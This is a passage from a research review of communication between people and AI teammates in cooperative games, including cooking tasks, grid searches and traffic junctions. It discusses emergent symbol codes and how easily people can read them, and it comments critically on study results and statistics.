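Suppose the player has asked for lettuce while a finished soup sits in the pot. With invented numbers, the model might give chopping lettuce a probability of 0.6 and a value of 0.2, and plating the soup a probability of 0.05 and a value of 1. If α is 1, chopping scores −0.31 and plating scores −2.00, so the agent chops. If α is 4, chopping scores 0.29 and plating scores 1.00, so the agent plates the soup. The agent therefore puts the order first and goes back to earning points when it believes the order is complete.

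Liu and colleagues compared the full agent with versions that lacked one of the two models. They tested three difficult kinds of order, with ten orders of each kind and five attempts per order. They counted an order as a success if the agent completed it within a minute in at least three of the five attempts.

| | Full agent | Fast model only | Slow model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first macro action | 1.07 s | 2.30 s | 4.16 s |
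| Success with quantities ("Chop 3 Lettuce") | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Success with hints ("Alice Soup is about to timeout!") | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Success with references to earlier orders ("Chop 1 more") | 70% | 30% | 70% |

At three moves a second, a delay of 4.16 seconds lasts about 12 moves and one of 1.07 seconds about three. But the shorter figure measures the agent's first reaction, which may still follow the player's literal words. Used alone, the slow model correctly interpreted references to earlier orders as often as the full agent did, but it took about 31 seconds to complete such an order, compared with about 14 for the full agent, excluding failures. The fast model, used alone, had trouble stopping. After one request for a particular soup, it kept making that soup when no customer wanted it any more.

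Sixty volunteers then played, 15 in each of four kitchens. These are the average scores:

| Kitchen | Slow model only | Fast model only | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 80.9 | 92.5 | 114.4 |
| Bottleneck | 102.4 | 103.8 | 130.3 |
| Partition | 33.0 | 57.7 | 100.3 |
| Quick | 60.8 | 71.2 | 117.2 |

Each order earned 15 to 20 points, so the full agent's lead over the fast model alone equaled one or two orders in the first two kitchens and at least two in Partition and Quick. In Partition, a wall separates the cooks and neither can finish a dish alone. Quick has more orders at once and a faster pace. Volunteers also rated the full agent best for communicating accurately and for matching its actions to its messages. They preferred communicating with the fast model over the slow one, mostly because of the slow one's delays.

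Every agent the volunteers played with could take orders. The researchers ran games without orders only with a player who followed a fixed routine of chopping ingredients. The volunteers' scores therefore show that an agent that takes orders should be quick and good at interpreting them, but not that it does better than an agent nobody can talk to.

*DPMT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) later used the same agent without orders as a baseline. Paired with a person who followed a fixed strategy, the agent averaged 99 points in Ring, 60 in Bottleneck and 87 in Quick. The volunteers scored higher with the talking version, but the gap doesn't measure the value of talking, because the volunteers could play as they liked and the games may have differed in length.

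Li and colleagues' own agent also works without messages. It uses a large language model to infer the partner's knowledge, habits and next goal from their actions, and a small one to act. With the fixed-strategy partner it scored 121, 101 and 104 in the same three kitchens. Thirty people who played freely also scored more with it than with the silenced agent, and rated it 4.0 to 4.1 out of 5, against 2.8 to 3.2. By watching its partner, an agent can evidently learn some of what it would otherwise learn from orders. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older agent, since its designers built it to receive orders.

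### Messages in both directions, one direction or neither

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what somebody else knows, wants and intends. When a person and an agent both try to do this, each is modelling a partner who is also modelling them. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines how this works with and without messages, whereas the volunteer study had no silent condition.

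The kitchen serves three burgers, worth 15, 20 and 25 points. Players lose 10 points for missing an order or serving the wrong dish. The burgers share ingredients, so a player who sees the agent pick up bread can't tell which burger it is making. The researchers chose this design to give partners a reason to talk.

People moved with the arrow keys and sent messages by clicking one of 11 buttons with the mouse. Most buttons sent "We need" followed by the name of an item. The others were for emergencies such as fires, and for praise or criticism. This vocabulary carries at most log2(11) ≈ 3.5 bits per message, slightly more than the League of Legends ping wheel. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o mini, could write any message of fewer than ten words. Every 25 steps, and whenever the person sent a message, it decided whether to send one.

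Prewritten rules kept the agent working while the language model adjusted its plans in the background. In one of the two versions, the model also wrote a short analysis of the person every 75 steps, including whether they dealt with the most urgent orders first. The agent used this analysis to choose its actions and messages.

The researchers recruited 80 people and kept 68 after removing incomplete data and passive players. Each person played three games with each version, without knowing how the two differed. For each version, the table gives the average of each person's best score from the three games.

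| Who could send messages | People | Agent without partner model | Agent with partner model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Nobody | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Averaged over the two agents, silent teams scored 179 and teams with two-way messaging scored 164. The 15-point gap equals the score for one lettuce burger, the lowest-scoring item on the menu. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect of messaging on performance as statistically significant, but they give no p-value for the scores. Based on the published standard deviations, the gap is between 1.6 and 2.2 standard errors, depending on how closely a person's two scores are correlated, before any correction for comparing four groups. Messaging probably lowered the scores, but chance could also explain the gap. A large benefit from messaging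 looks unlikely.

Using the best of three games reduces the influence of bad early attempts, which makes sense when people are still learning, but the scores then reflect what a team could achieve more than how it usually played. The study also counted failures. Teams with two-way messaging missed orders, served wrong dishes or started fires 0.77 times more often on average than teams in which only the person could send messages (p < 0.01).

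### Which part of messaging was the burden?

Participants who could send messages reported that doing so added to their workload and hurt their play. But nearly all of them averaged less than one message per game, so the time spent sending can't explain much of the loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, ran a later version of the game at four steps a second. At that speed, a 500-step game lasts 125 seconds, and a team that scores 179 earns about 1.4 points a second, or 0.7 for each cook. To lose 15 points, one cook would have to stand idle for about 20 seconds, far longer than it takes to click a button once.

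Reading the agent's messages might explain the loss. The agent could write about 20 times per game, and if it did so every time and each message distracted the player for one second, that would account for the whole loss. Most participants who received the agent's messages found it hard to pay attention to them and watched its actions instead. Teams in which only the agent could write also scored about 10 points less than silent teams. The number of messages the agent sent would help settle this, but the published results count only human messages.

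The messages did help some people who managed to read them, because they could skip a task the agent had announced it was doing. Others noticed that the agent's words and actions didn't match. Such mismatches matter a lot in a kitchen this small, since the player can see within a second or two whether the agent is doing what it announced.

The messages don't seem to have made the agent easier to understand either. After each game, people rated the statement "I can understand agent" from 1 to 5. The two groups that received its messages averaged 3.8, and the two that didn't averaged 4.1. The researchers report no test of this difference, and it may well be chance. Still, if the agent's plain sentences had made it much easier to understand, the groups that received them should have given higher ratings.

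### What the partner model added

Modelling the person did not significantly change the score, although it raised the agent's share of the work by two percentage points. In an earlier check with a scripted partner, the agent averaged 136 points over ten games with the model and 115.5 without it. The researchers took this as conclusive evidence that the model helps, but the gap is about 1.6 standard errors, so the model may help less than they thought.

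Zhang and colleagues report that people in every group felt better understood by the agent with the partner model (p < 0.001), but their table of ratings shows the opposite in one group. When only the person could send messages, the agent with the model scored 3.59 and the agent without it scored 4.00. Across all 68 people, the table implies an advantage for the model of less than 0.1 points on the five-point scale. The advantage was largest, at 0.39 points, in the group with no messages, where people had only the agent's behaviour to go by.

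Participants mostly said they felt understood when the agent coordinated with them by taking on the jobs they weren't doing. Those who could send messages also mentioned that the agent with the partner model followed their requests. People judged the agent's understanding by what it did next, whether or not they had sent it a message.

The 2025 follow-up had no message channel. Its 68 valid participants averaged 111.5 points with a partner-modelling agent in one kitchen and 103.2 with the same agent without the model. In a second kitchen, the scores were 160.6 and 152.0. Both gaps are too small relative to their standard errors to be convincing, although both favour the partner-modelling agent and each person played with both agents. In the second kitchen, people ranked the agent without the model higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they liked it because it did more of the work.

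### Faster models, and the scripts they still use

The follow-up also measured how much delay hurts performance. When language models had to choose every macro action themselves, small ones answered quickly but achieved almost nothing, while reasoning models chose better actions but too late. A simple set of rules beat all of them. The researchers therefore let such rules control the cook continuously while the language model revised them in the background.

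This helped the slowest models most. With scripted partners, OpenAI's o3-mini on its high reasoning setting scored −43 in a more conventional arrangement and 55 in the new one, and DeepSeek-R1 rose from 21 to 74. Both models date from early 2025. Their successors are far more capable, but researchers still tend not to have them choose individual moves. In *NestRL* (2026), GPT-6.1 plays using seven skills, such as picking up an ingredient or delivering a dish, and a path-finding program carries them out. The program calls the model only when a skill succeeds or fails.

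*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) extends the idea by having a language model write two decision trees, one to predict the partner's behaviour and one to choose the agent's actions. *DuoCook* (2026) removes the time pressure by pausing the game while the model runs. Five models that can interpret images completed between 7.5% and 35% of orders in its 20 kitchens. One model controls both cooks, so they don't need to communicate.

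Scripts that keep an agent moving while it thinks solve only part of the delay problem. The person still needs time to notice and understand the message while their own soup is cooking, and a faster model doesn't shorten that time.

### Drawing the agent's next moves

The game can reduce the reading by drawing the agent's intentions in the kitchen itself. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network on recordings of an agent's games. The network predicts the agent's next three actions from the last ten steps, and the game shows them as a trail of arrows and icons in front of the agent's cook. The agent doesn't change, and neither partner has to send anything.

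The researchers divided 87 people into three groups that saw no predictions, random predictions or the network's predictions. Everyone played in five kitchens with two agents, one trained by self-play and one trained with a variety of partners. The network's predictions significantly raised scores in four of the five kitchens. Random predictions brought no benefit, so the gain came from the information rather than from having something to look at. People who saw the network's predictions also felt better able to anticipate the agent than the other two groups did.

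This is the best controlled of the Overcooked comparisons between a channel and no channel, because the agents and kitchens stayed the same. As in the Honor of Kings tests, though, repeated games by the same person were analyzed as if they were independent, so the statistics somewhat overstate how certain the results are.

In the fifth kitchen, Clear Division, the work splits in an obvious way, with one cook filling the pots and the other serving. Most teams found this split by themselves and their paths hardly crossed, so knowing the agent's next move helped little. In the other kitchens, the cooks often had two reasonable routes to the same place, and the arrows showed the person which one to leave free.

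The arrows covered only the next three steps, or 0.6 seconds, since the game ran at five steps a second. They didn't commit the agent to any move, and they were often wrong. In games with people, the network predicted 60% to 87% of individual actions correctly, depending on the agent and the kitchen. A wrong arrow did limited damage, presumably because the display updated as the game went on and the player could see the agent turn the other way.

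### Telling people in words

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) put an agent's intentions into words. One of the agent's networks picks one of 12 subtasks at every step, and others carry it out. The software turned these choices into sentences such as "I want to put onion in pot" and either displayed them in a bar on the screen or read them aloud. Pilot players had found continuous commentary overwhelming, so the final version left at least six seconds between messages.

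Thirty-eight people took part, 14 with no explanations, 14 with text and 10 with speech. Players without explanations averaged 125 points and players with them averaged 114, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). Text and speech produced similar scores. Players improved by 11.2 points per session with speech, 8.0 with text and 5.4 with no explanations. These differences could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.236), and players who start badly have more room to improve.

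Several people in the text group said they hadn't noticed the messages until later sessions, but nobody in the speech group reported this. Speech is probably the better choice for a busy player, who can listen without looking away from the kitchen to read a message bar. The study was too small to show whether speech improves players' scores.

The agent sometimes switched subtasks after announcing one, so its actions no longer matched a message that had been accurate when it was generated. This is a general risk when an agent reconsiders its plan several times a second but can send a message only every six seconds. The arrows avoid this by predicting less far ahead and updating more often, but they can't show why the agent is moving in a particular direction.

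### How much should the agent say?

The right amount of talk may depend on how hard the task is. In *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Shrutika and colleagues (2024) had 16 people play with four versions of an agent in an easy, a medium and a hard kitchen. The inactive version never communicated. The passive one answered requests, the active one also suggested strategies about every 20 seconds, and the "superactive" one gave instructions for every subtask.

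The passive version behaved exactly like the inactive one until the player asked for something, so comparing the two is a good test of a channel for orders. In the easy kitchen, the passive version did best, averaging 83.6 points, while the other three averaged about 44. The superactive version scored higher than the passive version in the medium kitchen. The active version did best in the hard kitchen, where players complained that the agent's advice wasn't good enough to be worth the trouble.

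These rankings are fragile. Each average comes from only 16 games of 60 seconds, and most are below 53 points, the score for one correct soup. The paper also gives a second figure for the passive version in the easy kitchen, close to 40 points, which would remove its lead.

Players sometimes preferred a version of the agent that scored lower. In the easy kitchen, more than half preferred the inactive version, even though it had the lowest score there. In another comparison, the superactive version scored nearly twice as much as the passive one, but 56% preferred the passive version and nobody chose the superactive one. Yet players rated the agent as more intelligent and more trustworthy the more it talked, so people can apparently be impressed by a talkative teammate and still not want to play with it.

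### Why the results differ

Time pressure explains part of the disagreement. Liu, Shrutika and colleagues stopped the clock during discussions, and their players generally scored more with an agent they could talk to. In the burger kitchen the clock kept running, and the silent teams did best. Stopping the clock means that messages use up no playing time, but it also gives the player time to think, which might raise the score even if the agent ignored every word. To separate these effects, the silent group would need the same pauses.

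Time pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the players who saw arrows were also timed. They could take in the agent's plan without looking away from the kitchen or reading anything. The attention each message takes seems to burden players more than the existence of a channel does.

Messages also help less when players can see what their partner is doing. A player who can see the agent carrying lettuce to the chopping board learns nothing from the sentence "I will prepare the lettuce". A message adds more in Pommerman and in large parts of an Honor of Kings match, where partners can't follow each other so closely. The results for the arrows fit this explanation, since they helped when the agent's route was unclear but not when the roles were obvious.

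The burger kitchen was designed to make the agent's intentions hard to see, but the agent followed a simple rule. Unless the language model intervened, it worked on the order with the least time left, and the screen showed the orders and their countdowns. A player could learn this within a game or two and would then have little reason to ask. Participants said they understood the agent by looking for consistent patterns in its behaviour, although some complained that it didn't always put urgent orders first.

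The effort of sending a message probably affects how often people use a channel more than it affects their score. In the burger kitchen, players had to reach for the mouse while steering with the keyboard, and most didn't bother. Spoken orders, like those in Arena Breakout, would remove that effort. People may also expect less from talking to an agent. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) found that as the task became harder, people in all-human teams talked slightly more, while people in teams with an AI talked less. Players in the burger kitchen also stopped talking to the agent when they were busiest. The paper suggests that talking less contributed to the lower performance of the teams with an AI, but in the burger kitchen the silent teams scored highest.

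None of these experiments hid the partner from view or ran the same game both with and without a clock. The software Sheng and Paleja used for their silent cooking teams would make the clock comparison fairly easy. Their game advanced only after every player had chosen an action, so nobody lost moves by stopping to think. If their teams could also send messages, any gain would show how much the information helps when sending it takes no game time. Running the same kitchens in real time would then show how much of that gain remains.

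## Symbols invented by agents: can people learn them?

In the games described so far, the designers or the rules fixed what the basic messages meant, or the agents used ordinary language. In emergent communication, the designers supply only a set of symbols, and the agents develop the meanings during training. The agents may come up with useful messages that no designer thought of, but a person who joins the team has to learn what the symbols mean.

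### How a symbol gets its meaning

Suppose a lost child knows where it is, and the parent searching for it does not. The child can send a 1 or a 2. At first, it picks at random and the parent wanders at random. In one game, the child happens to send 1 from the left side of the map while the parent walks left. They meet, both score, and training makes both choices slightly more likely. After thousands of games, 1 means "left", though with different luck it would have come to mean "right".

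The process can also fail if the child sends 1 from everywhere, because the parent learns to ignore the message and the child then gains nothing by varying it. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) reports the same problem in two neural networks. The first sees examples of a rule for transforming coloured grids and sends eight symbols from an alphabet of 32. The second has to apply the rule to a new grid. When the first network learned only from the second's success, with all the rules mixed together from the start, it sent nearly the same message whatever it saw, and the pair solved 2.3% of unfamiliar three-step transformations. When training began with single operations, a useful code developed and the pair solved 15.8%.

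### Vectors, arbitrary tokens and prototypes

Many agents exchange continuous vectors, which are lists of numbers that can each take any value, such as (0.31, −0.87, 0.05). They can carry a lot of detail, but the messages hardly ever repeat, so a person can't learn them as a vocabulary. Discrete tokens do repeat because they come from a fixed set.

The standard kind of symbol is the one-hot token, a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. A set of three tokens is (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every pair is the same distance apart, √2, so knowing what two of them mean gives no clue to the third.

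Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, proposed prototypes, which are discrete tokens with learned positions. The agent first picks a one-hot token d, then multiplies it by a table T of coordinates:

message = d × T

Since d contains a single 1, this picks out one row of the table. The number of tokens stays fixed, but training can move them closer together or further apart. For example, with made-up coordinates, "upper left" might be (0.1, 0.9), "upper middle" (0.2, 0.8) and "lower right" (0.9, 0.1). "Upper left" is then 0.14 from "upper middle" and 1.13 from "lower right", so the distances between tokens reflect the distances between places.

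Training over a noisy channel encourages agents to place tokens with similar meanings close together. Noise is most likely to cause a token to be mistaken for one close to it, which does little harm if the two stand for neighbouring places. Tucker and colleagues had agents guide each other to one of nine landmarks over a noisy channel. The agents scored −100 with prototypes and −132 with one-hot tokens, where zero would be perfect.

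They also tested whether people could use the positions. The agents' tokens stood for ten kinds of picture, six of animals and four of vehicles. Participants saw a chart with eight of the tokens labelled in English and one unlabelled, and chose which of two pictures the unlabelled token meant. They were right 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With positions taken from a model of English, they were right 66% of the time, which is not significantly different (p = 0.073).

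One picture always showed an animal and the other a vehicle, which made the task easier because participants only had to see which group the token was closer to. The agents had also received partial credit for confusing one animal with another, which encouraged them to group the tokens this way.

### What agents lose, and how to make them say less

*Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) applied prototypes to team tasks. One task is a traffic junction with up to ten cars that can't see each other. At each step, each car moves forward or brakes, and the cars must exchange messages to avoid collisions.

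The researchers also wanted the agents to send fewer messages, because people can miss or forget important ones in a constant stream. Each agent has a gate, a part of its network that decides whether to send anything at a given step. Training has three stages. First the gate stays open, so the agents learn to use messages. Then they control the gate themselves but earn more for keeping it open. Finally, they pay a penalty for missing a message budget. If b is the share of steps on which they should send a message and c is the share on which they do, the penalty is

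(b − c)/b when c is below b, and (c − b)/(1 − b) when c is above b.

With a budget of 30%, an agent that sends messages on 15% of steps receives a penalty of 0.5, as does one that sends them on 65%. The published formula has the opposite sign in the second case, presumably by mistake, since that would reward exceeding the budget. Two other terms depend on how fast the penalty is changing and how much of it has built up. Karten and colleagues found that the method works only when its settings are chosen carefully.

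These are the results for teams made up only of agents at the medium-difficulty junction, averaged over three training runs:

| Type of message | Share of steps with a message | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous vectors | 100% | 99.7% |
| Prototypes | 100% | 95.9% |
| Prototypes, budget of 50% | 44.5% | 94.7% |
| Prototypes, budget of 30% | 26.1% | 93.1% |

Switching to prototypes lowered the success rate by 3.8 percentage points, which means about 14 times as many failures. At an easier junction, agents succeeded 99.3% of the time with either kind of message. Cutting the messages by almost three-quarters lowered the success rate by only another 2.8 points. At least 30% of the messages had carried no information, so the agents could drop those without doing worse.

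Restricting agents to discrete symbols hurts performance more in some tasks than in others. In Capone's grid task, the eight symbols did almost as well as a continuous channel (19.1% against 19.2%) when the second network's errors also helped to train the first. In *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), discrete messages matched continuous ones in a hunting game only when the agents could choose from about four billion possible messages, far too many for a person to learn.

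### Finding a lost child

Karten and colleagues then had people play the parent-and-child game on a 9-by-9 grid, with an agent in the other role. During training, the agents had divided the 81 squares into nine patches with one token each, so a message carried at most log2(9) ≈ 3.2 bits. Tokens close to each other usually stood for nearby patches, and the distances between tokens accounted for about half of the variation in the distances between places (r² ≈ 0.5).

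Half the participants used prototypes and half used one-hot tokens. Both groups saw numbered dots in the same arrangement on a chart. A dot's position was a clue to its meaning only in the prototype group, because the researchers shuffled the one-hot tokens for each person. They told neither group what any token stood for.

Everyone played 20 trials in each role. As the parent, they saw one highlighted token and searched with the arrow keys. As the child, they chose one token and then watched a replay of the agent's search. A trial ended when the parent reached the child or after 20 steps. The researchers recruited 106 people and removed 30 who had not finished or had failed an attention check. These are the average numbers of steps, so lower is better:

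| | Prototypes | One-hot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both roles | 12.74 | 13.64 | 0.90 (p = 0.017) |
| Person sends, agent searches | 13.09 | 14.54 | 1.45 (p = 0.001) |
| Agent sends, person searches | about 12.4 | about 12.7 | about 0.35 (not significant) |

The last row follows from the other two, since everyone played both roles equally often.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to changing only the legibility of the messages. The two groups had the same task and chart, and differed in whether the layout made sense. It is unclear from the description whether they played with the same trained agent, so a difference between agents could have contributed. Still, the benefit when people sent the messages is fairly convincing, though modest at 10% fewer steps.

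Karten and colleagues suggest that prototypes helped less when people were searching because people keep exploring after a misleading message, while the agent relies on the token. If so, the small difference in that role doesn't show that people read both sets of tokens equally well, since some may have paid little attention to the token and looked around instead.

The evidence that people learned the tokens is mixed. As the trials went on, they decided faster but did not find the child, or get found, in noticeably fewer steps. When people chose tokens, the correlation between trial number and reaction time was −0.24 with prototypes and −0.08 with one-hot tokens. Squaring these correlations shows that practice explained about 6% of the variation in reaction time with prototypes and less than 1% with one-hot tokens.

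The researchers treat shorter reaction times as a sign of lower workload, but people also answer faster when they get used to the buttons or stop trying. Those explanations would apply to both groups, though, so the larger speed-up with prototypes probably reflects some learning. The difference in steps also suggests learning, because people who had learned nothing about the tokens should have done equally badly with either set.

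Twenty trials are very few for learning an arbitrary code, since with nine patches, a person playing the child would be in each one only about twice. That may be enough to notice that neighbouring dots mean neighbouring patches, but it is hardly enough to memorize nine unrelated pairs. With a few hundred trials, the one-hot group might well catch up.

Both groups had to learn a code, although nine buttons labelled "top left", "centre" and so on would have carried the same information and needed no practice. The study had no group that used such buttons, so we don't know how much worse prototypes work than plain words. It also had no group without messages, so we can't tell how much either set of tokens helped.

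### Crossing a blind junction

The second experiment tested how often agents should send messages. Each participant drove one car through the junction among five to nine agents. Participants did not have to learn the tokens, because software translated them into warning triangles on the squares where other cars might be. The software also sent messages on the participant's behalf. Of the 142 people recruited, 16 did not finish and were excluded. The other 126 were split into three groups, and each person played 20 trials.

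| Agents' message budget | Reached the destination | Average progress | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of steps | 74.6% | 11.23 | 1.12 s |
| 50% | 80.1% | 11.74 | 0.98 s |
| 30% | 79.1% | 11.57 | 1.16 s |

People did better when the agents sent fewer messages, but agent-only teams did slightly worse. A designer who chose the message rate by testing agents with each other would therefore have set it too high for people. The agents in the three groups were trained separately, so they may also have driven differently, but the agent-only results give no reason to think that those with smaller message budgets drove better.

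The difference in success was statistically significant (p = 0.026), but the test treated all 2,408 trials as independent even though each person contributed about 19 of them. Assuming independence, the gap between the 50% and 100% groups is 2.6 standard errors. If lasting differences between people accounted for only 5% of the variation in success, the gap would shrink to about 1.9 standard errors. Fewer messages probably helped, but the result needs to be replicated.

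The reaction times are harder to interpret. The group with a 50% budget reacted significantly faster than the other two, and Karten and colleagues conclude that too many messages overload people while too few are hard to remember. But the 30% group reacted most slowly and crashed less than the group that received every message. Either a heavier workload did no harm here, or reaction time is a poor measure of workload. Some drivers may have been slower because they were careful.

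Translation also couldn't add information that the tokens lacked. The agents sent the same token whether they were about to move or brake, so a triangle showed the driver where a car might be but not what it would do next. Agents trained together could predict that because they all drove by the same policy, but a person had to guess.

No group drove without messages, and one that did would presumably have done badly because all the other cars were invisible. The study therefore supports sending fewer messages but not sending none.

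### Choosing messages from a chart

Li and colleagues let a person replace an agent's choice of message in their hunting game, where four predators chase four prey on a 7-by-7 grid. Two predators have to be next to a prey to catch it, and one that tries alone loses points. The predators can't see each other, so they rely on messages. In this test, each message was one of 16 four-bit strings, such as 0110.

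The researchers recorded what trained agents saw each time they sent a message. They then plotted these situations as dots on a chart, with similar situations close together, and labelled each dot with the message the agent had sent. Dots with the same message tended to cluster. During a game, a red cross marked where the current situation belonged on the chart, and the person chose the message that seemed most likely from the nearby dots. The other three predators kept choosing their own messages.

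Teams scored slightly lower when a person chose one predator's messages than when the agent chose them, but higher than when software chose them at random. The human average comes from only 20 episodes, and the other two come from 200 each, so the size of either gap is uncertain.

This is weak evidence about whether people can understand the code. A person or a short program could do the job by matching the cross to the nearest label, without knowing what 0110 meant or how the other predators would respond to it. The result does show that the agents used their messages consistently enough for someone else to predict them, and people could not learn the code without that consistency. The experiment did not test whether people could learn it well enough to play without the chart.

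### Later tests with people

Few later studies have tested people on invented codes, and none of those below repeats the comparison between prototypes and one-hot tokens. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) still calls the interpretability of such languages a notable gap. Most of the newer experiments let the person help shape the code, which seems better than asking them to learn a finished one.

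Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, gave 45 people made-up words such as "watopo" for pictures that varied in shape, colour and number. The words had no system, much like one-hot tokens. After two rounds of study, people picked the right label about 47% of the time but could write it only 10% of the time. They then used the words to tell a partner which of four pictures they meant, and could change the words as they went. Fifteen pairs of people improved from 52% success in the first round to 80% in the fourth. The other 15 people played with the language model Llama 3 70B and succeeded 66% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

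Pairs did better when similar pictures had similar names, which supports the idea behind prototypes. The codes that people and the model developed together were more like the codes of human pairs than the codes the model developed with a copy of itself. The model seems to have adapted to its human partners more than they adapted to it.

People and AI models can also fail to agree on names when they use ordinary words. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs had to find short names for abstract shapes. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) reports that in this study, pairs of people and pairs of AI models improved over 50 rounds, while mixed pairs did poorly. Asking the model to be more concise didn't solve the problem.

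In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2025), 69 people and a computer agent sorted ten objects under the signs A, B and C. The person couldn't see the objects' colours, and the agent couldn't see their shapes or sizes. The agent's signs fitted the combined information much better when it weighed the person's suggestions than when it rejected them all (0.77 against 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1). An agent that accepted every suggestion scored 0.72, not significantly worse than the one that weighed them. The agent has to use the person's suggestions, but the study doesn't show that it needs a sophisticated rule for weighing them.

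A system can also adjust its signals by watching what the person does. Christie and Losey (2023), in *LIMIT*, used lights to guide people to a missing phone. Their method favours signals that maximize

H(action) − H(action, given the phone's location),

where H measures how unpredictable the person's actions are. The difference is large when people move in many directions overall but in a predictable direction for each location. The 37 people in an online test guessed the location more accurately with signals learned this way from simulated users than with a random code. Eleven others tried lights, sounds and air-filled bags that adapted to them during use, and did better than with a rival method. Such a system can suit its signals to one user, but the next user may need different ones.

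Language models start out fluent in English, but they can also abandon it when messages have to be short. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), one model sees a sick alien's symptoms and another has the treatment instructions. Pairs of commercial models wrote English and succeeded in 92% of rounds when they had 2,000 characters per round. When they had only 150 characters and could agree on conventions between rounds, they often invented codes. In one code, "@L12gA" meant sounding a gentle tone at all six faces of the cube-shaped alien for 12 seconds, starting from the left.

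Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that most people would struggle to decode such messages without a lot of time and context, though they didn't test this. The budget at the traffic junction limited how often agents sent messages but didn't change the tokens. Limiting length rewards agents for packing more meaning into each character, so a designer who wants brief, readable messages would do better to limit the number of messages.

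New AI partners could learn some of these codes by watching earlier rounds, and they often asked about symbols they didn't understand, for example by sending "P7?". The people looking for the lost child couldn't ask what a token meant. Letting them ask might have helped more than rearranging the dots.

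## Training agents' messages to stay close to human language

A designer can train agents to produce messages that people find easier to read, instead of asking people to learn a finished code. Any extra demand on the messages could make the agents worse at the task. Researchers have tried requiring that messages stay simple and that they resemble sentences.

### Utility, informativeness and complexity

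Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, trained agents to balance three quantities. Utility is the team's success at its task. Informativeness is how accurately a listener could reconstruct what the speaker saw from the message alone, whatever the task. Complexity is the number of bits the message gives about what the speaker saw, so a vocabulary that makes finer distinctions is more complex. The trade-off between informativeness and complexity is known as the information bottleneck. The agents try to maximize

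λU × utility − λI × reconstruction error − λC × I(X; C),

where X is what the speaker sees, C is its message, I(X; C) is the complexity and the three λs are weights.

A toy vocabulary shows what λC does. Suppose a speaker sees one of four equally common colours, which sit at 0 (red), 3 (orange), 4 (yellow) and 10 (blue) on an invented scale. The listener sees that colour beside one of the others and has to pick the right one. It also guesses the colour's position on the scale. With λU = 1 and λI = 0.1, the best vocabulary depends on λC:

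| Vocabulary | Complexity | Correct picks | Average squared error | Best when λC is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four words | 2 bits | 100% | 0 | below 0.19 |
| One word for orange and yellow, two for the rest | 1.5 bits | 92% | 0.13 | 0.19 to 0.54 |
| One word for red, orange and yellow, one for blue | 0.8 bits | 75% | 2.17 | 0.54 to 1.67 |
| One word for everything | 0 bits | 50% | 13.19 | above 1.67 |

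Orange and yellow merge first because confusing them causes the smallest error. With a heavy enough penalty, the speaker's messages carry essentially no useful information. In *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022) saw the same merger when they raised the penalty on trained agents.

Training adjusts a network in small steps, which is awkward when the speaker has to choose between separate words. The researchers' method, VQ-VIB, therefore starts with continuous vectors. The speaker's network turns its observation into a cloud of possible vectors with a centre and a spread. It draws one at random and replaces it with the nearest entry in a codebook, a list of learned vectors. If the draw is (0.3, 0.7) and the codebook contains (0.1, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.2), the speaker sends (0.1, 0.9), because it is 0.28 from the draw and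 the other entry is 0.71 away.

The complexity penalty pulls every cloud towards the same standard cloud centred on zero. As the penalty grows, the clouds for different sights overlap more and their vectors land on the same few codebook entries, so the speaker uses less of the codebook even though its size stays the same.

In one test, a speaker that knew a target's location had up to 100 codes for guiding a listener there. Raising the penalty made the speaker use fewer codes, each for a larger area, and the team's score fell. At any given complexity, VQ-VIB scored higher than one-hot tokens or prototypes. Enlarging the codebook from 9 to 100 entries brought VQ-VIB's score close to that of unrestricted vectors, while the other two methods gained much less. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that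 rewarding informativeness also helped agents learn faster across three domains.

The researchers also compared the agents' colour vocabularies with survey data on 110 human languages. For each language, they found the agent vocabulary that divided 330 colours most similarly. The average dissimilarity was 0.16 for agents trained on all three quantities and 0.42 for agents trained on utility alone. Agents using one-hot tokens also averaged 0.16, so the similarity came from the training objective rather than the arrangement of the codebook. Part of the gap probably arose because varying the penalty produced a wide range of vocabularies to match against, while training on utility alone produced a narrow one.

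A code that covers the same colours as "yellow" is still a list of numbers, so someone has to tell the player what it means. Tucker et al. (2022), in *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints*, translated between English and the agents' codes for simulated English speakers. More complex codes helped, but only until they were as complex as the English. A partner apparently gains nothing from extra distinctions that their own language doesn't make.

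### Borrowing a language model's sentences

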